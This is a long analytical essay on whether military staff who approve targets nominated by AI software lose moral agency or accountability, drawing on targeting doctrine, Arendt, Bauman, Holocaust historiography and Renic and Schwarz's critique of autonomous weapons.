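# Moral distance and bureaucratized killing among operators of AI targeting systems

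## How a target proposed by software reaches the person who approves it

AI targeting support is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for military attack and leaves the decision to strike to a person. Armed forces have long used computers to sort intelligence, but the newer systems apply machine learning to more phone records, drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted messages than any staff could go through. Israel has reportedly used several of these systems in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel. The American system is Maven. *Beyond Targeting*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, repeats press reports that Maven was key to supporting the pace of strikes in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026.

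Several critical scholars, including Elke Schwarz, Neil Renic, Lucy Suchman and Peter Asaro, argue that this kind of work damages the moral agency of the people who do it, meaning their capacity to see that an act raises a moral question, judge it and act on that judgement. Part of their argument concerns moral distance, which is anything that makes the human consequences of an act less immediate to the person who does it. Physical distance can have this effect, and so can a screen, a number or a colleague who handles an intermediate step. Another part concerns how the work is organised, and Asaro uses the term "bureaucratized killing" for killing organised as office work.

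"Operators" here means everyone who handles or approves a proposed target, from the analyst and the legal adviser to the commander and the weapons crew. Whether the critics are right depends a good deal on what these people do at work. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argued that any analysis of human control over weapons should start from targeting practice. Claims about the people who exercise that control should start there too.

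### One nomination, followed through

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out American doctrine, divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. Staff repeat and overlap these phases. In deliberate targeting, they plan strikes on known targets. Dynamic targeting covers targets that turn up during current operations, usually the present 24 hours, and requires a faster response. The case below is invented, and real forces differ in who does what.

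An armed group is firing rockets from a city, and the commander of a multinational force has made the group's rocket crews a priority. Before any software runs, this guidance settles what staff will look for, how they must identify it and who may approve an attack. Under NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, a target can be any area, structure, object, person or group of people. The United States entered a reservation because its own definition is narrower and requires a target to perform some function for the adversary. Under the US definition, a man in this city becomes a target through what he does for the armed group, which staff usually have to infer.

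Signals staff collect the movements and contacts of tens of thousands of phones, while drone crews film the streets. They can report a faulty sensor or a phone that has changed hands, but they have no target to refuse because the software has not yet proposed one.

The software then compares each phone with the phones of men who intelligence officers already believe are in rocket crews. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes this kind of matching, in which a person becomes a potential target because his pattern of life correlates with that of other suspects. One phone scores 0.87. Engineers and intelligence officers chose the examples, the features and the threshold earlier, and nobody acts when the phone is scored. They could have rejected a feature as misleading, but they could not have objected on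 behalf of this man because they had never heard of him.

Such a score can be wrong in ways that a person who sees only the number cannot detect. A taxi driver hired by rocket crews, for example, would move much as they do and could receive a similar score. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Technologies* (Pfaff, 2020) describes a real case of this problem from Iraq, where some units used software to pick the safest convoy routes from records of past attacks. The software recommended a road on which American soldiers then died in an attack. Convoys had stopped using that road because it was so dangerous, so the recent records showed no attacks there. The program was rudimentary and nobody was using it to choose whom to kill, but a person who knew the road would have caught an error that was not apparent from the recommendation alone.

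The software then ranks the man fourteenth on a list of two hundred. The order determines whom the analysts look at before they run out of time. An analyst can strike a name off the list, but it is much harder to object to an omission, or to notice that the list leaves out everyone the software could not score.

The intelligence analyst who opens the file sees the score, a map of the phone's movements, a diagram of contacts and some drone footage of the house where the phone is at night. She may reject the match or ask for a second source, such as an informant's report. If she passes the file on, her command formally nominates the man as a target, and other staff take over. The Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives the steps as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization, with separate lists for anything staff may attack only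 under restrictions or not at all. Staff check the intelligence during vetting, then check during validation whether an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Staff at either stage can send the file back.

People disagree about how much of the later work is independent of the machine. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE that defends Israeli practice states that the Israeli military confines AI to the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which people corroborate the findings and legal advisers review both the facts and the lawfulness of an attack. The article describes a procedure, and if officers follow it, sceptical reviewers have several chances to catch a bad score. They have fewer if corroboration consists of looking again at the same phone data.

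A targeting officer then matches a weapon to the house and estimates the damage a strike would cause around it. A legal adviser checks the result against the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Under American doctrine, the lawyer advises the commander, who makes the decision, so a legal objection is a serious obstacle but not a veto.

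By this stage the case for a strike fits on one sheet. Teaching slides from the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War (2018) include a sample, which lists: a target number, a one-line description of a headquarters, a collateral damage level, a bomb type, the desired effect ("neutralize"), the types of intelligence used, a sentence of military purpose and the restriction "Night time attack only". The collateral damage level is 5, the level that calls for a casualty estimate, and the figures "D:250, N:12" appear beside it. These seem to be the expected casualties by day and by night, which would explain the restriction. If so, someone has acted on the moral problem, which the sheet records in about ten characters.

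The commander, or an officer to whom he has delegated the power, approves or refuses the nomination. He sees its sheet among others, perhaps with a photograph and a short briefing. Formally, he can reject the nomination, postpone it, change the weapon or demand to know where the 0.87 came from, and he is legally expected to use this power. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that humans must determine the lawfulness of the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute, and that they remain accountable for those determinations whatever tools they use. His time to check is limited, but Human Rights Watch says in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot use the lack of time as an excuse.

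A weapons crew receives the coordinates and time of a strike and the munition to use. They may be the only people in the chain watching the house in the last minute, and they can abort if children come into the yard. They probably can't see the software's score for the target or the reasons for it, and must trust that others have identified him correctly.

After the strike, analysts follow doctrine and assess whether the bomb hit and whether the attack achieved what the commander wanted. They cannot tell from an image of a collapsed roof whether the dead man belonged to a rocket crew. Unless someone investigates that, the analyst who passed the match and the commander who signed the sheet may never learn of a mistake, and the software may keep the case as another confirmed example.

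### Targeting support, autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), uses nearly the same test. Under it, a weapon that needs no further input once someone has activated it is autonomous, even if a supervisor can override it. Such weapons don't have to use AI, and some are not new. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) notes that a definition this broad includes many loitering munitions and the close-in guns that most navies use to shoot down missiles. Tan (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that Americans still argue over where the boundary lies.

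According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by AI targeting support does harm only if a person accepts it and acts on it. This difference is important for the person at the desk because targeting support relies on human judgement as the safeguard.

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on its setting. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages on its own. The American directive also seems to leave out a program that only produces a ranked list in a headquarters, since, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, it does not apply to systems that are not weapon systems.

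The usual phrase for what separates the two categories is "human in the loop". Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, describes three levels of human control. A human in the loop must authorise each use of force. A human on the loop supervises a system that can detect and fire by itself, and may have only a limited time to veto. When the human is off the loop, the system identifies, tracks and attacks without human involvement. The invented nomination above had humans in the loop at half a dozen points.

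Bode objects that "human in the loop" describes a person's position but says little about what that person does. The human can be there only to reassure, with no real effect on the decision. Official language does not rule this out. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Congressional Research Service quotes an American government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term with no fixed level. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the directive's phrase into statute, together with "ultimate human responsibility". An officer who glanced at the sheet for ten seconds and one who spent an hour on it could both claim to satisfy this wording.

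The mechanism critics cite most often is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bode notes that it grows under pressure and stress, which are common in war, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that the human can become a "passive approver". In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute the assumption behind much policy that support tools merely add to human judgement. They argue, from reported Israeli practice, that the tools already take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and can narrow what is left for the human to decide.

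Staff who no longer have to read every intercept by hand could spend the saved time on the doubtful ones, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed tools, properly used, may help to reduce civilian harm. Whether they do so in practice probably depends on the workload and on what commanders do with the time saved.

### Three claims inside one thesis

The thesis under examination is that approving machine-made nominations weakens the moral agency and accountability of those who do it. Put like that, it runs together three claims:

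- Operators feel less responsible. Felt responsibility is how far a person experiences an outcome as his or her own doing.
- Operators exercise less judgement. Exercised judgement is a matter of whether a person examines a nomination and could reject it, whatever he or she feels.
- Operators become harder to hold to account. Answerability is a matter of whether someone can be identified, questioned and sanctioned for a strike.

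Suppose that the man in the house was indeed a taxi driver, and that he died with his family. The officer who approved the strike had looked at the sheet for half a minute and checked nothing. He learns the truth from a news report and cannot forgive himself. He feels deeply responsible, although he exercised no judgement when he approved the strike. His name is on the approval, so he can also be made to answer for it. Now suppose that a colleague spent an hour on a similar file, demanded a second source and rejected the nomination. She thinks of it as paperwork and soon forgets it. She exercised judgement while feeling hardly any responsibility, and if her headquarters keeps no record of who reviewed what, no outsider could establish that she did so.

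The definition of moral agency gives some reason to keep feeling and judging apart. Pfaff quotes the philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who asked what a machine would need in order to count as a moral agent. They required it to detect possible harm or neglect of duty and regulate its behaviour accordingly, but they did not require guilt. There would be a case for adding guilt if people who feel nothing may stop looking for harm, but that is a causal hypothesis about people and needs its own evidence.

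Answerability can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's state of mind. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren. Four and a half months later, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, noted that the US Department of Defense had still issued no official statement. Whatever part software played, nobody can infer from that silence what the people who approved the strike felt or how carefully they checked. Pfaff distinguishes between failing to hold a responsible person to account and having no responsible person to hold. An institution can fix the first problem by removing the obstacles to accountability. Someone has usually signed off when AI supports targeting, so the harder cases are those in which that person could not reasonably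 have discovered the error.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. Evidence about how responsible people feel comes from interviews, memoirs, clinical studies, and experiments that measure how far people experience an outcome as their own. Clinicians also study moral injury, the lasting distress that follows from having done, allowed or witnessed something one believes is wrong. All of this evidence is open to selection bias, because soldiers who talk to journalists may be those the work troubled most.

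Whether people exercised judgement is best assessed from how long they spent on a nomination, whether they opened the underlying intelligence and how often they said no. What they say about their feelings is nearly useless for this purpose. Even the rejection rate is ambiguous, because an officer who approves 98 nominations out of 100 may be approving them without scrutiny, or the analysts below him may have already removed the bad ones. Distinguishing the two requires cases in which someone knows the right answer, and these are rare outside the laboratory. The evidence for answerability is the presence or absence of approval logs, investigations, disciplinary proceedings and rules on who must sign.

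All three claims are also comparative. If operators feel, judge or answer *less*, the natural comparison is with the same staff working from a target list that people drew up. Approvers can get little information in that case too. The sample sheet with its "D:250, N:12" comes from ordinary targeting instruction and doesn't mention AI. Evidence that officers approve strikes from a few lines of text would therefore count against modern targeting in general. It would count against the software only if it showed a difference between the two kinds of list.

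## Arendt and Bauman on killing as administrative work

Many of the critics' arguments about AI targeting support come from two writers trying to explain the Holocaust. Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. Zygmunt Bauman, a Polish-born sociologist who spent most of his career in Britain, argued in 1989 that the Holocaust depended on the ordinary methods of modern administration. People usually cite them together to show that a person can kill many people from a desk without hating anyone. But Arendt thought the official at the desk had failed to do something he could have done, whereas Bauman was explaining how an organisation makes him indifferent. Anyone who argues that a targeting system damages its operators has to address that difference.

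### Arendt: the official who does not think

Eichmann's trial opened in Jerusalem in 1961, and Arendt published her account of it, *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, in 1963. She considered his boasting a common vice and gave more weight to his almost total inability to see anything from someone else's point of view. One of her examples is his account of forcing Jews to emigrate. He said that he and the Jews had been pulling together, and that when Jewish officials came running to him with complaints and requests, he tried to help. It doesn't seem to have occurred to him that they came because he had them in his power.

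Eichmann also talked in stock phrases. Arendt wrote of his "heroic fight with the German language, which invariably defeats him", and he told the court that officialese was the only language he knew. She found parts of the police transcript funny, but she took his language seriously as evidence because she thought set phrases had protected him from the reality of other people. Bălan (2024) argues in *Thinking, Totalitarianism, and Tribunals* that when a regime restricts the words a society may use, its people lose a means of imagining that things could be different.

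Arendt called Eichmann's condition thoughtlessness. In *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, a 1964 essay that the *Montréal Review* reprinted in 2023, she described thinking as a silent conversation with oneself. It takes no special intelligence or education, so thoughtlessness is different from stupidity. The few Germans who refused to take part in the regime's crimes had asked themselves whether they could live in peace with themselves afterwards, and had decided that they couldn't. Respectable people with firm moral rules did worse because, Arendt thought, they were in the habit of applying rules and exchanged one set for another.

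An organisation contributes by supplying rules that an official can apply without having that conversation. Some may even be humane. Nazi directives told officials to avoid "unnecessary hardships", and when a police interrogator suggested to Eichmann that this sounded ironic, since the deportees were being sent to their deaths, Eichmann did not understand the remark. Arendt wrote that his conscience rebelled at cruelty but not at murder. She thought consciences dulled so easily partly because the regime still prohibited some things. An official who had stolen nothing, taken no bribes and avoided needless cruelty could feel that he had behaved properly. The regime also introduced its measures gradually, and officials accepted each one, arguing that refusing would make things worse.

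The organisation tells the official how to do the work and what counts as doing it decently, so he stops asking what the work is for or how it looks to the people it is done to. He carries on conscientiously for as long as he receives instructions.

Arendt also criticized bureaucracy for its effect on the people who have to deal with it. In *On Violence* (1969) she used the phrase "rule by Nobody" for an intricate system of bureaus in which no one can be held responsible. She reasoned that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to account for itself, bureaucracy must be the most tyrannical kind, because there is nobody left to answer for what it does. She called it "a tyranny without a tyrant" in an essay version for The New York Review of Books.

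Arendt rejected the conclusion that nobody in a bureaucracy is guilty. She said political scientists rightly describe officials as cogs, since an office has to keep running whoever fills it, and in those terms it is true that somebody else would have done Eichmann's job. But a court tries a particular person, and it asks whether he did what the prosecution says he did, and why. If he answers that he was only a cog, the court asks why he became one or continued to be one. Arendt accepted the system as a mitigating circumstance, as a defendant's poverty might be, but not as an excuse.

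Arendt disliked the word "obedience" for the same reason. She argued that children obey, but adults who carry out a policy support it, because no leader can accomplish anything without help. She thought these adults should therefore be asked, "Why did you support?" At the end of *Eichmann in Jerusalem*, she wrote the verdict she thought the judges should have given. In it she grants, for the sake of argument, that only misfortune had made Eichmann a willing instrument of mass murder, but she condemns him anyway because he had carried out the policy. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) acknowledges that many readers have still taken the perpetrators she described for puppets.

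Arendt argues that bureaucracy makes it harder to hold anyone answerable, because outsiders cannot find anyone to question. She still considers each official guilty of what he did, though a court may treat his circumstances as mitigating.

### Bauman: the organisation that removes the question

Bauman, in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), complained that his fellow sociologists treated the Holocaust as a part of Jewish history that could teach them nothing about modern society. He also distrusted explanations that stopped at German history or Hitler's character. *Bauman on the Holocaust* (2021) quotes a summary by the sociologist Ali Rattansi, according to which such explanations absolve everybody else. Bauman asked what normal modern institutions had contributed, and much of his answer concerns the division of labour.

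In a large organisation most people handle a fragment of the work, and the same fragment can serve many ends. Bauman's example was a chemical plant that makes napalm. Its workers do not think of themselves as burning children, and would be surprised if anyone else did. The senior official who gives the general order may know just as little about its effects. Many people work between the order and the death, and they see only the colleagues on either side of them.

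Each official can still do the task well or badly. Bauman argued that technical responsibility takes the place of moral responsibility. Officials judge their work by whether it is prompt, accurate and economical, and so do their superiors. Such an official may be deeply conscientious, working late, correcting his mistakes and worrying about letting the next office down. He still has a sense of duty, but he now feels it toward his colleagues, his superiors and the job.

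Paperwork also changes what an official sees. Bauman pointed out that a railway manager measures his load by weight and distance, whatever is in the wagons. He thought dehumanization begins when people are reduced to quantities, and that this happens in benign offices as well.

This account rests on Bauman's claim that morality begins in one person's direct encounter with another, before society has any influence, an idea he took from the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Sociologists had generally held that society teaches people morality. On Bauman's view, moral concern is strong at close range and fades with distance, and he drew support from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments. When an organisation separates an act from its result, the moral impulse that might have stopped the act therefore no longer restrains it.

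Tuleikytė (2016) quotes a speech in which Bauman said that all social organisation neutralises moral behaviour. One way, he said, is by "stretching the distance between action and its consequences beyond the reach of moral impulse". Best's *Agency and structure in Zygmunt Bauman's Modernity and the Holocaust* lists this strategy as the "denial of proximity". It also lists the "effacement of face", by which some people cease to count as objects of moral concern, and the "reduction to traits", by which officials deal with a person's separate characteristics, never the whole person.

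Bauman called the result adiaphorization, from an old theological term for matters that are neither commanded nor forbidden. Ebuka, in *Bauman on Moral Blindness*, explains it as placing acts outside the "universe of moral obligations". An official in this state no longer sees his work as something that can be right or wrong, just as most people would not see the choice of a typeface that way. If someone raises the question, he can refer it to his superior or to a specialist colleague, who can pass it on in turn. Bauman called this "floated responsibility", and according to Best, he equated it with Arendt's rule of nobody.

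The reduction of people to traits fits targeting software most closely. In the invented case of the rocket crews, the analyst saw the man as a phone with a score. But a card index of suspects also reduces people this way.

### Two meanings of "erodes agency"

The officer who approved the strike on the taxi driver did so after a glance at the sheet. Arendt would say that he could have stopped to consider what he was doing, and she would ask why he kept supporting work done this way. Bauman, at least as Best reads him, would say that the officer never faced the moral question because the organisation had arranged his work so that he wouldn't. Both accounts fit what he did, but they differ over whether he was able to consider that question.

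A critic who says that the system "erodes agency" has to decide whether it destroyed the officer's moral agency, meaning his capacity to see and judge, or only made judgement easier to skip. If it destroyed that capacity, there is no point in blaming him for not using it, and the blame moves to whoever designed the work. If he still has the capacity and doesn't use it, he is to blame, but "erodes" is too strong a word for what the system did to him. Critics often claim both that operators can no longer judge and that they escape punishment they deserve. These claims can't both be fully true, because nobody deserves punishment for failing to do something they couldn't do.

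Best makes a version of this objection to Bauman. He argues that, in Bauman's account, processes of rationalisation drive people's actions and leave them no power to act otherwise. He also finds it contradictory that Bauman gives people an innate moral impulse but says the organisation always prevents them from acting on it. This is a little unfair, since Bauman ends the book by insisting that some people did put moral duty above their own survival and that this matters, however few they were. Still, Bauman says far more about how organisations suppress conscience than about how some people continue to follow theirs.

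Arendt and Bauman can be reconciled if the organisation makes the moral question harder to notice without making it impossible to notice. Bauman then explains why most people in a given job go along with it, and Arendt explains what one may ask of any one of them. Her allowance for mitigating circumstances already leaves room for this. It also helps to look at more than the moment of approval. An officer who can hardly think by his two-hundredth file of the night could think on the following day, and Arendt's question about why a man continued to be a cog applies then. (He may not be free to leave his post, which would count as mitigation. He could still complain about the pace.)

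Their disagreement about conscience is harder to settle. Arendt's refusers stayed out because they could not have lived at peace with themselves if they had taken part. Bauman wrote that the more rational the organisation of an action is, the easier it becomes to cause suffering and "remain at peace with oneself". If he is right, a person can consult the feeling Arendt relied on and find nothing wrong. Arendt could reply that an official who has never asked himself whether he could live with his actions hasn't consulted that feeling at all. That seems correct, but then her safeguard protects only people who are already disposed to think, and she gives no method for producing more of them.

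The reconciled view can at least be tested. If the organisation of the work matters, changing the workload or the distance from the victims should change how most people behave. If people keep the capacity to judge, some people doing the same job under the same conditions should refuse. If nobody on a staff ever refused, that would give some support to the stronger wording, although it might only show that refusal was heavily punished.

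### The historians' objections

Arendt may have been wrong about Eichmann. David Cesarani, in *Eichmann: His Life and Crimes* (2004), traced how a fairly ordinary salesman adopted the SS view of Jews as a racial enemy and became a willing organiser of genocide. He also pointed out that Arendt had attended only part of the trial. Bettina Stangneth went further in *Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), using papers and recorded conversations from Argentina, where Eichmann lived in hiding during the 1950s. He wrote long justifications of what he had done, and he talked at length and with pride to a circle of Nazi sympathisers, regretting that the killing had stopped short. Stangneth argues that Eichmann, on trial for his life, was largely performing the dull functionary whom Arendt saw in court.

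Eichmann had a motive to distort in both places, since he needed to look small in Jerusalem and wanted to look important among old comrades in Argentina. Arendt knew he boasted. She also didn't think he lacked all convictions, and Kohn (2020) includes "idealist" alongside "murderer" and "clown" in the subtitle of *Arendt's Eichmann*. Even so, the Argentine material makes it very hard to keep using Eichmann as the standard example of a man who killed without conviction.

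Arendt's concept of thoughtlessness holds up against this evidence better than her portrait of Eichmann does, because a fanatic can be just as incapable as a clerk of seeing things from his victim's side. Arendt did not mean reasoning when she wrote of thinking, so pages of reasoning in Eichmann's hand do not refute her. It is hard to imagine anything he might have written that would, which should worry people who rely on the concept. It describes a moral failing well, but it is much weaker as a causal explanation, because the main evidence that a man was thoughtless is usually that he did the terrible thing without apparent trouble.

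The officials of the German railways are a better example than Eichmann of killing as administrative work. Raul Hilberg, the historian on whom both Arendt and Bauman drew, studied these officials. They charged for deportation trains by the passenger and the kilometre, at third-class fares, with a discount for large groups and free travel for children under four. Working out these bills required only arithmetic, whatever the clerks believed about Jews, and the deportations depended on people who did jobs like this.

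Bauman's account has difficulty explaining how many people the Germans and their helpers killed at close quarters. They shot perhaps two million Jews, often near their homes. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows one of the units responsible, Reserve Police Battalion 101, many of whose members were middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish village of Józefów. He was visibly distressed, and offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. About a dozen of the roughly five hundred men accepted. Others dropped out or slipped away once the shooting had started, and Browning estimates that between 10 and 20 per cent of those assigned to shoot avoided it. The rest killed about 1,500 people at point-blank range.

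These men had no screens, numbers or intermediate steps between themselves and the people they killed. Moral distance therefore can't be necessary for ordinary people to commit mass killing. A defender of Bauman might answer that propaganda had already distanced the men from their victims, since his idea of proximity is more social than physical. Kadiroğlu and Akan (2025), in *Confronting Moral Responsibility and Adiaphorization*, explore his ideas through *The Zone of Interest*, a film about the Auschwitz commandant's family, who live comfortably on the other side of the camp wall. The defender's answer has some merit, but if "distance" means whatever allowed the killing, it explains nothing. Anybody who uses the idea should say what the distance consists of before looking at what people did.

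Best offers another explanation for cruelty at close range. He argues that the Nazis developed their own moral code, which encouraged people to master their feelings for the sake of the community and so to be cruel to outsiders. Someone who follows such a code has noticed his pity and overridden it, perhaps with some pride, whereas in adiaphorization the moral question never comes up.

The aftermath of the Józefów massacre supports the view that distance makes killing easier. The men returned to their barracks shaken and angry, ate little and drank heavily. In later operations, auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war did much of the shooting, while the battalion cleared ghettos and forced people onto trains to the death camp at Treblinka. When prosecutors questioned them in the 1960s, the men said much less about the deportations than about that first massacre, although the deportations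 killed far more people. Browning concluded that dividing the work and moving the killing to the camps had relieved most of the psychological burden. SS leaders also worried about the strain on shooters elsewhere in occupied Eastern Europe, and this was one of their reasons for turning to gas.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has problems. The men were under criminal investigation, which gave them a motive to stress how much the shooting had upset them. They were also getting used to killing during the same months in which their part in it became less direct, so habit may account for some of the change. Browning noticed that they spoke of physical revulsion far more than of moral objection, and most of them went on shooting. A man can be sick after a massacre that he never thought of refusing to join, so strain is some evidence that he felt responsible but very little evidence that he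 exercised judgement.

Trapp's offer is the detail that most supports Arendt. Men in the same unit responded differently to the same order on the same morning, and Browning found that those who refused suffered no serious punishment. So the men could refuse, but most didn't. Browning gives a good deal of weight to conformity. A man who stepped out left the killing to his comrades and risked looking weak in front of them. An officer on a targeting staff could come under similar pressure from colleagues waiting for his signature, and that pressure would not depend on his distance from the target.

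### How far the comparison reaches

Arendt said that most of her argument applied to totalitarian governments, and in discussing state crime she set aside acts against other nations. She was writing about killing that served no military purpose and whose victims were innocent even from the ruling party's point of view. A targeting staff that follows its own rules is looking for people who take part in the fighting, though it may still kill many civilians and may break the law. An analyst who discovers that a man on the list drove a taxi has found a mistake by the staff's own standards and can get his name removed by pointing it out, whereas a conscientious clerk in Eichmann's office could have found almost no comparable mistakes.

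The two kinds of official also differ in what they know. Eichmann knew where the trains were going, but the officer with the sheet may not know whether the man belongs to a rocket crew. To find out, he needs the underlying intelligence and the time to read it; he can't learn it by reflecting on the morality of killing. It would be right to call him thoughtless if he had both and it never occurred to him to look.

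Courts expect a soldier to recognise a criminal order because it stands out. Arendt quotes an Israeli military court, which described unlawfulness as flying "like a black flag" above such an order. In Nazi Germany, she observed, the flag would have flown above the rare decent order, such as Himmler's instruction in the autumn of 1944 to stop the deportations. Targeting staffs generally work under laws that still forbid the deliberate killing of civilians, so they do not face that reversal. Their difficulty is that a bad nomination does not stand out, because it arrives on the same form as a good one and with the same legal review.

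Arendt's attack on the "lesser evil" also applies poorly to targeting staff. German officials claimed after the war that they had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse, and Arendt answered that people who choose the lesser evil quickly forget that they chose evil. An analyst who stays on a targeting staff to throw out weak nominations may be saving lives. It would be odd to tell her to resign unless the campaign as a whole were criminal. Some critics of Israel's war in Gaza believe it was criminal and call it genocide, which Israel denies. If they are right, far more of Arendt's argument applies to the people who worked on it. But whether they are right depends on the war's aims and conduct, not on how a headquarters handles its files.

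The Holocaust shows that careful, divided, rule-bound work is compatible with killing on an enormous scale, and that much of this work requires no unusual cruelty. That is reason enough not to assume that a headquarters full of decent professionals will stop of its own accord, but it doesn't show how often such work goes wrong. Bauman started from an extreme case and found bureaucracy in it, but hospitals and famine-relief agencies also divide labour, turn people into numbers and judge their staff by procedure. His claim that all social organisation neutralises the moral impulse cannot explain why one organisation kills people and another feeds them. Procedure can also restrain killing. A form with a box for expected civilian deaths requires somebody to work out a figure, and the signature lets an investigator identify who signed it.

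## Renic and Schwarz on the loss of moral agency among those who kill

In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz (2023) argued that autonomous weapons reproduce the moral problems of calm, well-organised killing and sometimes make them worse. Supporters of these weapons often say that a machine would fight more humanely than a soldier because it doesn't panic or want revenge. Drawing on the kind of history that Arendt and Bauman wrote about, Renic and Schwarz replied that some of the worst killing in modern history was calm and well organised.

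Renic and Schwarz write about people who design, deploy or supervise an autonomous weapon. None of these people approves target nominations one by one, so anyone who wants to use the argument against AI targeting support has to check whether it holds for someone who does.

### The argument about autonomous weapons

Renic and Schwarz do not object to organisation as such. Armies have always needed it, and the laws of war are themselves standard rules that limit violence. They object to "intensified systematization", their term for violence in which calculating, classifying and optimising for "the act of elimination" come before everything else. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

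1. Intensified systematization degrades its targets. It sorts them into fixed categories, which hide the differences between individuals that bear on whether it is just to kill them.
2. It also degrades the people who do the killing, by leaving them less room for judgement, personal responsibility and second thoughts.
3. An autonomous weapon always kills in this way, because it can recognise a person only as a pattern in data.
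4. Restraint in war depends on people who see their targets as human beings and are able to stop.
5. **So** autonomous weapons endanger restraint in war.

Renic and Schwarz support their claim about the killers mostly with historical evidence, starting with a letter that the German philosopher Günther Anders wrote in June 1959 to Claude Eatherly, a former American pilot then in psychiatric care. Eatherly had played a fairly small and distant part in the bombing of Hiroshima and felt immense guilt about it. Anders told him that people could now be used "like screws in a machine", in actions whose effects they could not imagine and could not have approved if they had. Eatherly's guilt makes him an awkward example of lost agency. His case supports the idea that such work makes its effects hard to imagine beforehand, but it is evidence against the idea that people who do it feel nothing afterwards.

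The next case is Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense and a former Ford executive, wanted to run the war by numbers, and the most important was the body count. Units came under pressure to report dead enemies, while the category of "enemy" expanded to include almost anyone in peasant clothes. Wayne Smith, an American medic, called the system "a real incentivizing of death". This is good evidence that a bad measure of success can corrupt the people who work under it. It is weaker evidence about calm or distance, since many of the soldiers killed at close range while frightened or angry.

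Renic and Schwarz also discuss the American drone programme. Officials first justified its targeted killings as strikes on confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but the standard slipped as the strikes became routine. An intelligence source told a journalist that analysts stopped using a target's name and called him a "selector" instead. Barack Obama later said the machinery "started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms and remind everyone that this wasn't target practice. His remark supports the worry about routine, though it also shows that someone at the top of the system noticed the problem and acted on it.

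In a footnote to this case, Renic and Schwarz concede that dehumanization in the drone programme worked mainly at the level of policy, and that many accounts of the crews describe intimacy and strain. If that is right, the programme is a poor example of what they call agent degradation, because the people nearest to the killing kept seeing the victims as human.

Renic and Schwarz also draw on colonial warfare and the Nazi camps, but explicitly say they are not claiming moral equivalence. They describe systematization as a spectrum from the unproblematic to the genocidal. They place autonomous killing far from the genocidal end and find only "an echo" of the past in it. The disclaimer is fair, but it leaves only Vietnam and the drone programme as evidence of what the organisation of the work does when nobody is aiming at genocide, and both cases have the weakness just described.

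### Kelman's three processes at the targeting desk

Later in December 2023, after the Israeli magazine +972 reported on the Gospel, Renic and Schwarz extended the argument to AI targeting support in *Inhuman-in-the-loop*. They acknowledged that the Gospel is not an autonomous weapon and that people decide on each strike, but called any comfort taken from this "misplaced". Both articles explain what happens to these people by drawing on Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist who asked in 1973 how ordinary people come to take part in massacres that their superiors sanction. Kelman thought hostility to the victims played a part, but he was more interested in three processes that weaken the inhibitions that normally stop people: authorization, routinization and dehumanization.

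Authorization occurs when someone with legitimate authority orders, encourages or tacitly permits violence. People who might have hesitated then feel that a superior has settled the matter, and they take part without really deciding to. According to Renic and Schwarz, a computer can acquire similar authority. Although it doesn't outrank the commander, it looks neutral and cleverer than he is. He rarely understands how it reached its result, and he may have only seconds to respond. In the 2026 article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, Güneysu predicts that soldiers will treat the machine's solutions like orders from a seasoned veteran.

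Automation bias fits targeting support better than it fits an autonomous weapon, because an analyst who opens a file with a score of 0.87 has a recommendation to defer to, and somebody who has launched a weapon that needs no approval does not. But trusting an expert is different from obeying a superior. A surgeon who relies on a scan doesn't feel ordered to operate, and she expects the blame if she removes the wrong kidney. Kelman was describing people who thought the responsibility had passed to someone else. An officer could likewise check the software's recommendation less than he should and still regard the strike as his own, so evidence of automation bias is not enough to show authorization.

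A targeting staff may also have ordinary authorization from a human superior. A commander who tells his officers that they may rely on the list has authorized them in exactly Kelman's sense, whether or not the software has any authority of its own.

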